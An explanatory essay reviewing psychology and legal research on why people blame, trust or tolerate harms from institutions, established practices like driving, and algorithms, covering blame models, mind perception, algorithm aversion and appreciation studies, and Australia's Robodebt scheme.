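# Why people tolerate harms from institutions but reject identical harms from machines

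## What the claim says and how it is tested

People who study public reactions to artificial intelligence (AI) often encounter the claim that the public tolerates harm from companies, agencies and long-standing practices that it would not tolerate from a machine. Here, an "institution" is any organisation or established practice that acts through many people and rules, such as a tax office or the road system. A "machine" is anything that decides or acts by computation, from a simple forecasting formula to a self-driving car.

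For example, a welfare office refuses a woman a payment she is entitled to because its staff misread her records, and she goes two months without the money. In another town, a computer program misreads identical records in the same way, and another woman goes two months without the same payment. According to the claim, neighbours who hear about the office's mistake will only grumble about bureaucracy, while those who hear about the program's mistake will want it switched off.

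César Hidalgo, whose team ran dozens of experiments on how people judge machines, argues in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that people tend to measure AI against perfection, when they could measure it against a person who does the same thing with the same result. A fair test therefore has to compare how people judge the two. But "tolerate" and "reject" each cover several judgements, and people may be harsher on the machine in one and harsher on the person in another.

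### Four judgements in one claim

Wrongness is a judgement about how far an act, such as the refusal, broke a moral rule, whereas blame is a judgement about how far an agent, such as the office or the program, deserves criticism or penalty for what happened. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, treat this difference as basic. Someone can call an act "just wrong" without giving grounds, but someone who blames a clerk owes an explanation of what the clerk knew or could have done instead. They cite a study in which fewer than 2% of ordinary people's definitions of blame mentioned the wrongness of a behaviour.

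Trust, or choice, concerns whether the neighbour would let the office or the program handle her own claim in future. Here researchers often report algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgement even when an algorithm performs as well or better. Acceptable risk is the highest rate of error or harm she would allow, such as a certain number of wrongful refusals per hundred claims.

A person can, without contradiction, be strict on some of these and lenient on others. She may think the program's refusal is exactly as wrong as the office's, since a woman lost her money either way, but blame the program less because a program can't understand that it is doing wrong. She may still want a human to decide her own claim, but accept a program that errs a little more often than the staff if it cuts the wait by weeks.

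Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, found a similar pattern when they asked people in the UK whether a public servant or an AI program should decide claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit. When the program matched the staff on speed and accuracy, respondents slightly preferred the public servant. Across the other combinations of speed and error, they were willing, on average, to accept about five percentage points more wrongful refusals to get a decision one week sooner. They look averse to machines when choosing who should decide, but fairly forgiving about the risk of error.

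Confusing different moral judgements, such as wrongness and blame, can make the research look more contradictory than it is. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews experiments in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save four. Far fewer people called the sacrifice wrong when a robot made it than when a human did. Yet people blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting, while they blamed the human much more for acting. Saying that people judge robots more leniently would fit the result on wrongness but miss most of the result on blame. Separating these judgements does not resolve every disagreement. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which reviews studies of moral judgement more broadly, describes the evidence as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

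### Person, institution, machine

The claim compares institutions with machines, but most experiments compare a machine with one person. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) uses stories about a single character, Alice, who is either a person or a machine. Even Dong and colleagues, who study government, gave respondents "a public servant" as the alternative to the program, and the same government is responsible for both.

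This gap matters because people who judge a robot more harshly than a repairman may not judge it more harshly than the mining company that employs the repairman. An individual has a face and a conscience, and can apologise. A company has lawyers, procedures and thousands of staff, and people may well react to it differently from either a person or a robot. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared all three in the same story, but few other studies have. Evidence about individuals can show that people treat machines in a special way, but it is little help in judging whether they are indulgent towards institutions.

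### How a vignette experiment works

Real cases seldom separate the machine from the institution. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched its Child Benefit records against Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and confirmed that the claimant was ineligible in 38% of the matches it investigated (National Audit Office, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026). More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning (National Audit Office, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*). Staffing problems contributed to one of the errors (Dunton, *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, 2026). Someone angry about this could be angry at the data match, the short-staffed team or the managers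 who approved the scheme, and it would be hard to tell which from the anger alone.

Researchers avoid the problem by using vignette experiments. Participants read a short story and give ratings, and the researcher changes one detail, such as who acted, while leaving the rest alone. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 US adults a story about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. If nobody acts, the four die; diverting the train to a side rail kills one miner standing there. Some participants read about a human repairman at the switch, others about a repair robot. In each group, 71.1% said that diverting the train was permissible. Another group read about the same robot but was also told that the company's engineers had programmed it, and 61.8% of that group said the same. If the added fact made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only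 about three times in a hundred. Mentioning the company's engineers seems to have made participants stricter, which fits poorly with the idea that human organisations soften judgement.

Chen and Xie used a between-subjects design, in which each participant saw only one version of the story. This resembles ordinary life, where a person whose claim is refused gets one letter from one source. But it also means that no participant tolerated a harm from the repairman and rejected the identical harm from the robot. Chen and Xie instead compared the averages of separate groups.

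In a within-subjects design, each participant judges both versions. The researcher needs fewer people because a harsh rater is harsh both times, so the harshness cancels out when the two ratings are compared. But participants can see what the researcher is varying. Someone who rates a clerk's mistake and then the same mistake by a program may repeat the first rating to look consistent, or change it because they think a change is expected. The design is therefore better for learning what people think on reflection than how they would react when the mistake happened.

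Many studies combine comparisons between groups with comparisons within the same participant. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant nine stories but only one kind of Alice. In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI gives a person an instruction that leads to bank accounts being hacked. Separate groups read versions that gave the person different amounts of freedom, and every participant rated both the person and the AI.

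#### Reading an effect size

Rating scales differ from study to study, so researchers often convert a difference into an effect size called d:

d = (one average − the other average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. Dong and colleagues used a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program), with 50 meaning no preference. When speed and errors were equal, the average answer was 45.4 and the standard deviation was 28.7. That gives d = (45.4 − 50) / 28.7 = −0.16. The minus sign means that, on average, answers leaned towards the public servant.

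A d of −0.16 is small by a common convention, under which effects below 0.5 are small, those from 0.5 to 0.8 are medium, and those of 0.8 or more are large. If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of −0.16 would put about 56 people in a hundred on the human side of the midpoint and 44 on the machine's side. With a sample of several hundred, chance is an unlikely explanation for this lean, but the lean is slight. Between two groups, a d of 0.8 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 71% of the time. A difference can be statistically secure even when most people in the two groups give similar answers, which the phrase "people reject machines" tends to hide.

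### How people get from a harm to blame

Of the four judgements, blame has an especially detailed theory behind it. Malle and colleagues propose a path model, in which an observer works through a series of questions and each answer settles what comes next. For the refused benefit the path runs like this:

1. The observer notices that something has broken a norm. A woman with a right to a payment did not get it.
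2. The observer asks whether an agent, either a person or a group, caused it. If a flood destroyed her application, the observer may feel sad or angry but has nobody to blame.
3. If an agent did cause it, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. If so, the agent's reasons set the amount of blame. A caseworker who refused the claim out of spite gets the most. One who refused it because she had good grounds to think the papers were forgeries gets much less.
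5. If the agent did not intend the harm, the observer asks about obligation and capacity instead. Did the agent have a duty to prevent the harm? And could the agent have prevented it, which takes both the foresight to see it coming and the means to stop it? Blame follows only if the answer to both is yes.

An early step on this path makes it hard to blame a program, because Malle and colleagues count someone as a proper target of blame only if he or she can understand norms and adjust to them. An observer may agree that the program produced the refusal, decide that it lacks these capacities, and look for a person behind it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the path into yes-or-no questions for mock jurors about harms involving generative AI. They asked about the causal role, duties and capacities of the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. They left out reasons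 because nobody in their stories meant any harm.

Blaming an institution becomes difficult at a later step, when people ask who could have prevented the harm. In an interview with Andrew Aghapour, *Blame Series Bonus*, Malle discussed a cancelled flight. The passenger knows that the airline didn't strand him on purpose, so he wonders whether the person at the counter, the pilot or the chief executive could have prevented it. He can't tell, so he doesn't know where to direct his displeasure. This suggests that people may blame an institution only mildly because they don't know whom to blame, rather than because they tolerate the harm.

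Barbara Spellman criticized the model in the reply *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, arguing that observers may go back and forth between who is to blame, what caused the harm and how things might have gone otherwise. If so, someone who already dislikes a program may rate it as more of a cause because of that dislike, and the causal rating would then be a poor explanation of the blame. Malle and colleagues allow some flexibility in the order of the questions, particularly when the observer already knows a later answer. They also admit that direct evidence on obligation is sparse, since most experimental stories give the agent an obvious duty. This gap matters for machines because it is far from obvious what duty a program could have.

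### Seeing a mind in the agent

Intentions, reasons and foresight all belong to minds, so a great deal depends on how much mind people see in an office or a program. Psychologists call this mind perception. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 surveys in which people compared 13 characters, among them a baby, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot, on capacities such as feeling pain or making plans. The answers fell along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and it takes in self-control and memory. Experience is the capacity to feel, as in hunger, fear or joy. (Other researchers have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions.)

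The two dimensions matter for different moral questions. The degree to which people thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with its agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with its experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with its experience (0.85) and weakly with its agency (0.26).

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US participants to rate 26 entities, including an adult human, a corporation and 14 AI systems, on the same 0-to-100 scales for agency and experience. The adult human scored about 94 for agency. The AI systems' agency scores ranged from 22, for a robot puppy, to 39, for a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, and all of them scored below 17 for experience. The corporation scored high on agency and low on experience.

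They also scored "moral agency", the capacity to do right or wrong. A self-driving Tesla scored highest among the AI systems, at about 55, compared with 94 for the adult human. The corporation scored higher than every AI system, with a large effect size. This score needs careful interpretation because it averages two different judgments, how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how far the entity would deserve to be held responsible.

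Even so, the simple version of the claim is hard to reconcile with how people see the corporation. They think it has little capacity to feel, so a lack of feeling can't by itself explain why they would forgive a company and condemn a program. They also see far more agency in the corporation than in any of the machines, which, based on Gray and colleagues' results, should make the corporation a more fitting target for punishment.

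## Whether people tolerate harm from institutions

People generally consider it appropriate to blame corporations. When researchers put a company and a person in the same story, participants don't judge the company more leniently, and jurors can judge it more harshly. People tolerate harm mostly when they are judging a familiar practice, such as driving, whose harms have many contributors and are spread thinly across many victims.

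### The groundwater experiment

*Guilty Artificial Minds* tests this question most directly. In Stuart and Kneer's story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Participants read one of three versions, in which Jarvis was an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot that could make its own decisions.

The versions also differed in the weather and in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Either the season was dry and many people fell seriously ill, or it rained so much that the fertiliser washed out and nobody suffered. Combining three agents, two states of knowledge and two outcomes (a 3 × 2 × 2 design) gave twelve versions, and each participant read one. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the US and analysed the answers of 513, after excluding those who failed an attention check or rushed.

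Participants rated how wrong the action was from 1 to 7, and then how much blame Jarvis deserved. Wrongness ratings hardly depended on what type of agent Jarvis was, and chance alone would produce differences that large about three times in four. With the other factors set aside, what Jarvis knew accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, while the type of agent accounted for about 4%.

That 4% came from the robot. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee in all four combinations of knowledge and outcome. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than either. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, though that difference was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame someone more when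 things turn out worse. They suspect that once there are victims, people look for a human, rather than a robot, to answer for the harm. The January 2021 preprint of *Guilty Artificial Minds* also suggests that people may blame partly to deter others, and that publicly unplugging a robot won't deter other robots.

The published version, from October 2021, reports the same 513 people and the same statistics on wrongness and blame. It presents the comparison between the person, the company and the robot as an open question, but in the preprint Stuart and Kneer had predicted that participants would blame the person most, the company less and the robot least. The result for the company went against that prediction, so they are unlikely to have written the story to produce it.

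This experiment is limited evidence because each version had only about 43 readers, too few to rule out a small difference between company and employee. Jarvis Ltd. is also unusually simple for an institution. It makes one decision and either knows about the pollution or doesn't, whereas a real company might have a laboratory that knew and a purchasing department that didn't. In every version, Jarvis acts for a farming company, Shill & Co., which participants never rated. Those who judged the robot leniently may have blamed Shill & Co. instead, which would be the opposite of tolerating harm from an institution.

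### How jurors and customers treat companies

Research on jurors suggests that people judge companies more strictly than individuals. In an early experiment, *Responses to Corporate versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989), the psychologist Valerie Hans and the sociologist David Ermann had participants read about workers harmed by either an individual or a corporation. Participants judged the corporation more reckless and more morally wrong for identical actions, and they recommended heavier penalties for it.

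A corporation's ability to pay doesn't fully explain why jurors treat it more harshly than an individual. Robert MacCoun tested this explanation in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1996) by adding a wealthy individual to the comparison. Mock jurors treated the corporation more harshly than the wealthy individual, whom they treated much like a poor one.

In *Business on Trial* (2000), Hans also describes interviews with people who had served on juries in real cases against businesses. Many thought well of business and were suspicious of the people suing, but they also expected a company to know more than an individual and to take more care. In terms of the path model of blame, they assumed that the company had a greater duty to prevent the harm and a greater capacity to do so. Jurors can therefore hold a company to a stricter standard and still decide in its favor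 because they doubt the injured person's story. An outside observer could mistake that decision for tolerance of corporate harm.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) compared customers' reactions to a company when its staff caused harm and when an algorithm caused the same harm. In the study, 251 people read that Fiat Chrysler had recalled 4.8 million vehicles because of a cruise control fault. Some were told that employees had made the mistake, and others that an algorithm had. The brand's average rating was slightly higher after the algorithm's mistake (4.59) than after the employees' mistake (4.17), with d of about 0.25.

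The same leniency appeared when participants had their own money at stake. In another story, an electronics retailer ran a fundraising advertisement that called Covid-19 "the Chinese virus". Participants could give up to 150 cents of their pay to the World Health Organization through the retailer. They gave about 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and about 8 cents if managers had. Srinivasan and Abi also tested whether people simply prefer companies that use algorithms, and found no reliable preference when an investment firm had made no mistake.

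Their explanation draws on mind perception. Participants saw less capacity to think and plan in the algorithm, held it less responsible, and so held less against the brand. This accounted for only part of the effect, and the leniency was fragile:

- When the investment firm's faulty program had the name Charles, participants rated the firm about as badly as when a human manager had made the mistake.
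- When Twitter showed users offensive posts, an ordinary algorithm's error left the brand with a rating of 4.76. An error by an algorithm that learns from data left it at 4.21, almost exactly the 4.20 that followed an employee's error.
- When a university wrongly rejected Asian American applicants by misjudging their personalities, the averages reversed, with 3.76 after the algorithm's error and 4.28 after the employees'.

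The Twitter result is the most relevant to present-day AI, because nearly all of it learns from data. If the result generalises, a company can expect little leniency for an AI system's mistake, but also no extra penalty, except perhaps where the machine was judging something as personal as character. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's summary of their research for marketers, advises companies to publicise any technological supervision of their algorithms, because customers react less negatively when they know about it.

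### Driving and other familiar harms

Driving is an institution in the other sense, an established practice. Drivers, carmakers, road engineers and legislators all contribute to it, and no single agent runs it. In 2019, driving killed 1,752 people in the UK and seriously injured 25,945.

*Motonormativity* (Walker, Tapp and Davis, 2023) tested whether people judge driving by the standards they apply elsewhere. In October 2016, the polling company YouGov asked 2,157 UK adults whether they agreed with five statements. About half saw statements about driving, and the rest saw the same statements with a word or two changed to make them about something else. Three quarters of those who saw the smoking version agreed that people shouldn't smoke in highly populated areas where others have to breathe the fumes. When the statement was about driving and car fumes, 17% agreed.

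Swansea University's *The blind spot that stops us seeing the dangers of motoring* (2023) reports a similar gap for theft, and Streetsblog USA's *The Dangers of Driving Are Way More Normalized Than We Think* (2023) reports one for the risk of injury. Goddard repeated the survey with 403 people in the US and found the same pattern (*Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, 2024).

| View | UK: driving version | UK: other version | US: driving version | US: other version |
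|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shouldn't drive / smoke where others must breathe the fumes | 17% | 75% | 20% | 94% |
| The police should act if a car / belongings left in the street are stolen | 87% | 37% | 95% | 54% |
| Anyone driving / working has to accept the risk of serious injury | 61% | 31% | 75% | 34% |

These gaps are very large for such small changes of wording, but they don't all measure tolerance of harm. The theft question is about sympathy for car owners, and belongings left in the street may sound abandoned in a way that a parked car does not. The fumes question compares activities with very different benefits. Keeping smokers out of crowded places causes them some inconvenience, whereas keeping cars out of cities would disrupt deliveries and commutes. Someone who weighs benefits against harms could consistently object to toxic air from cigarettes and accept it from cars, so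 Ian Walker, quoted by Swansea University, goes too far in calling this "nonsensical".

One pair of statements produced no substantial gap in the UK, and it was the pair closest to a business causing harm. Respondents considered whether a delivery driver, or a chef, could bend a few health and safety rules to keep a business profitable, and few approved of either. Walker and colleagues suggest that people excuse driving that they or their friends do, but see the danger when an identifiable group of other people does it. In the US, about 9% approved of the delivery driver's rule-bending and 6% of the chef's. If people were generally indulgent towards organisations, more respondents should have approved.

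Self-interest explains less than one might expect, because non-drivers answered most of the questions much as drivers did. The fumes question was an exception: 18% of drivers and 31% of non-drivers agreed that people shouldn't drive in populated areas. (Both figures are above the overall 17%, presumably because they leave out respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed.)

Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025), in *Why do cars get a free ride?*, asked 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the UK and the US to rate both versions of each statement. The gap on fumes remained, at 2.15 points on a seven-point scale, even though each person saw both versions. Other gaps were much smaller. Respondents were only 0.29 points less inclined to hold drivers responsible for harm than operators of dangerous machinery. People were more likely to think that nothing could be done about deaths from disease than about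 deaths from traffic, so the gap on deaths went the other way.

The answers to the five pairs were also inconsistent with one another, with a reliability score of 0.28, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Walker and te Brömmelstroet acknowledge that they chose the pairs somewhat arbitrarily. This evidence makes a single, general bias in favour of cars look doubtful. People accept fumes from everybody's exhaust, but they want a particular driver who hurts someone to be held responsible.

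### Voluntary, familiar and dreaded risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk the public accepts. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and using electric power, and compared them with the monetary benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they take them voluntarily than when others impose them. He also estimated that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

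Starr's method assumes that if people live with a risk, they find it acceptable. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally considered the current risks unacceptably high, even though they had been living with them. Any claim that the public "tolerates" a harm therefore needs to distinguish putting up with it from approving of it.

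Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes how dread and unfamiliarity shape the way people see a hazard. People dread a hazard more when it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfairly distributed, and it is less familiar when it is new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. Slovic argued that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains, whereas a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause an uproar because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

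Familiarity fits the driving results better than voluntariness does. Drivers choose to risk a crash, but the gap was widest for exhaust, which pedestrians breathe without choosing to. Road deaths also happen one or two at a time, so they seldom cause the dread that a single disaster would. New AI systems aren't yet familiar, which may be one reason people demand lower error rates from machines.

### Why established practices escape blame

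Familiarity can make a practice seem right as well as safe. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave the name "status quo bias" to the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), they found that people chose an option more often when a question presented it as the existing arrangement. Christian Crandall and colleagues found that the bias extends to serious harm. In *Status Quo Framing Increases Support for Torture* (2009), they told some US adults that the torture of suspects by American forces was new, and others that it had gone on for more than 40 years. The second group supported it more. Both versions described the same institution and the same harm, so the difference came from the practice's supposed age.

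System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people want to see the social order they live under as fair, sometimes even when it works against them. This could explain why some non-drivers excuse driving. But Mark Brandt analyzed large international surveys and found little support for the theory's boldest prediction, that disadvantaged people may defend the system more than others do (*Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?*, 2013). Non-drivers may instead have absorbed the views of the people around them.

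A third explanation does not depend on bias. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Suppose one official drafts a rule, another approves the budget, a third writes the letters and a fourth answers the telephone. Each can truthfully say that the harm could not have happened without the others. Malle's stranded airline passenger faces this problem at the check-in desk. Exhaust fumes are an extreme case, since each driver adds a tiny share of the pollution.

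When many people contribute to a harm, others assign less blame for it but don't find it any more acceptable. This also explains why people can blame Jarvis Ltd. as much as they blame an employee, yet direct so little anger at the road system. The story about Jarvis Ltd. has a clear culprit, which harms in daily life often lack. On this evidence, tolerance depends much more on whether the practice is familiar and the harm diffuse than on whether an institution caused it.

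### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was both institutional and automated. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period, so the scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

A student might earn A$26,000 in a year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights, she claims benefits and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her income evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have under-reported her income 13 times and to owe money. Under the scheme, she would then have had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips that were several years old.

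The program did this arithmetic correctly. The fault was in the decision to treat an average as proof of a debt, which had no basis in law. In 2021 Bernard Murphy, a Federal Court judge, put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, which is roughly A$4,000 each.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and traced the harm to ministers and senior officials. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and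 that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by releasing information about welfare recipients to the media. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred further individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

Robodebt can't show whether the public would have reacted differently to human staff making the same mistake, because automation also changed the scale. Staff had used averaging before with far less controversy, but they had used it much more sparingly. With automation, the government went from roughly 20,000 interventions a year to as many in a week.

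The case does show how a diffuse harm can persist for years before individuals are blamed for it. People complained publicly from the start of 2017, yet the government kept relying on averaging until November 2019. Until then, most recipients had to dispute their debts one at a time, and nobody they could reach at the agency had designed the scheme. A class action then combined their claims, and the commission used its legal powers to obtain documents and question the people who had made the decisions. Once the commission had established who knew what, it had little trouble blaming individuals, and it did not blame the computer.

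## How people lose confidence in a machine that errs

People can lose trust in a machine without blaming it. Someone who accepts that the computer was not to blame for Robodebt may still refuse to let a program assess her income again. In experiments, many people are willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, and then prefer to rely on a person who makes larger mistakes.

Psychologists had been comparing people with formulas for decades before anyone ran these experiments. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasts such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do. The studies compared the judgements of professionals who had studied each case with predictions from formulas that combined the information statistically. The formulas did better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues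 pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and beat the professionals far more often than they lost to them.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that clinical psychologists were hostile to Meehl's conclusions, and that anecdotes like this became received wisdom decades before anyone tested whether people distrust algorithms. Vrieze and Grove surveyed 183 clinical psychologists in 2009 and found that only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions. But clinicians can ignore a formula for many reasons, including the fear that it will replace them.

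### Betting on a forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that people turn against an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory played the part of MBA admissions officers. The applicants were real past students. For each one, participants received eight facts, such as an admission test score and an interview rating, and predicted how successful the student had been, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers had also built a statistical model that used the same facts.

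Participants were randomly assigned to four groups for the first stage. One group made 15 forecasts and learned after each how the student had done. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third made forecasts and saw the model's alongside their own, and a control group skipped this stage.

In the second stage, everyone made forecasts for ten new applicants. Before starting, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten, which was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile.

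Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet participants who had seen both sets of forecasts were much less likely to choose the model than those who had never seen it perform. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This was true even of participants who had seen the model outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

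Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the task and the human forecaster. In two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. Among those who had seen the model outperform the human, the drop was statistically significant only in the larger experiment. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study. Those who had seen the model's results were again less likely to choose it.

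Participants may have had a sensible reason to react more strongly to the model's mistakes than to their own. They had long experience of their own judgement and none of the model, so they could learn more about the model from 15 results. The experiment with the stranger partly supports this explanation. On a five-point scale, confidence in the stranger was 3.11 in the control group and 2.79 among those who had seen only the stranger's forecasts. The equivalent figures for the model were 3.30 and 2.86. Participants lost nearly as much confidence in an unfamiliar human as in the model, but they did not become significantly less willing to bet on the stranger.

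Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people would forgive an admissions committee more readily than an admissions algorithm. Their results don't show this, because the human forecaster was always a single amateur. The experiments didn't test whether people would keep relying on a committee after watching it misjudge 15 applicants.

### A small say in the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could correct it. They asked 288 participants to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

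In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% when they could move the forecasts by up to ten percentiles and 68% when they could move them by up to two. A change of two percentiles can do little to improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, and participants allowed this much changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They still made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't make any changes, because more of them relied on the model.

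The preference also persisted after feedback. In a third experiment, participants who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, had a higher opinion of the algorithm, and were more likely to choose it for later forecasts.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite of aversion by measuring how far people move towards advice. Participants make an estimate, receive advice and then make a second estimate:

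weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 pounds and changes her guess to 153. She has moved halfway toward the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.5.

Logg and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and changed only the label. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound too low. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people (d = 0.42). Participants also gave the algorithm's advice more weight when forecasting pop songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and even when predicting how a stranger would rate a possible romantic partner (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues showed the materials for the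 romance experiment to 119 academics, recruited mainly through a society for research on decision-making, and the academics on average predicted algorithm aversion.

Dietvorst and colleagues' findings on "algorithm aversion" and Logg and colleagues' findings on "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than those terms suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants favored the algorithm without ever learning how accurate it was. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who hadn't seen the model perform either, preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see results.

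The human alternative also differed, as most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between the model and themselves, which adds overconfidence as a factor. Logg and colleagues measured this by using the airline task without feedback. Among participants choosing between the algorithm and another person, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% among those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. The response format probably matters as well, because people who are unsure about advice can move part of the way towards it, but they can't compromise when they have to place a single bet on all ten forecasts.

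People do not always lose confidence in a machine after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which participants still preferred a computer system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes. People may also discount an algorithm's advice when they have had no feedback on its accuracy. When 70 US national security professionals received advice on four questions, including two geopolitical forecasts, they gave it little weight, whether it came from people or an algorithm. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received the algorithm's advice. Meehl's clinicians may likewise have been resisting outside advice in general.

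### Pooling the experiments

Because studies have produced conflicting results, several teams have turned to meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider two things when choosing between AI and a human: whether the AI seems more capable, and whether the decision seems to need personal treatment. They found that people preferred AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

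People tend to prefer AI for tasks such as estimating when an artist painted a picture, according to MIT Sloan. But MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) explains that patients often prefer a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even when an AI system is more accurate, because they feel that a doctor needs to understand their particular circumstances.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The figures here exclude eight outliers. A positive d means people preferred AI. The last column gives the range in which the effect in a similar new study should fall about four times in five.

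| AI seems more capable than humans | Personal treatment seems necessary | Average d | Expected range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

This framework is consistent with both earlier sets of experiments. Forecasting the pop charts or airline traffic needs no personal touch, so people rely on the algorithm as long as they think it is better. Seeing its mistakes lowers their opinion of its ability, and they switch to human judgment. The framework also implies that people choose the human when they think the two are equally good. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' data, in which most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

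The ranges in the table are wide, however. If effects follow a bell curve, roughly one new study in five would find aversion even in the most favourable conditions. The evidence is also indirect, because coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context, and participants may have disagreed with them. The most recent articles included are from 2022, so they offer little evidence about people who use chatbots every day.

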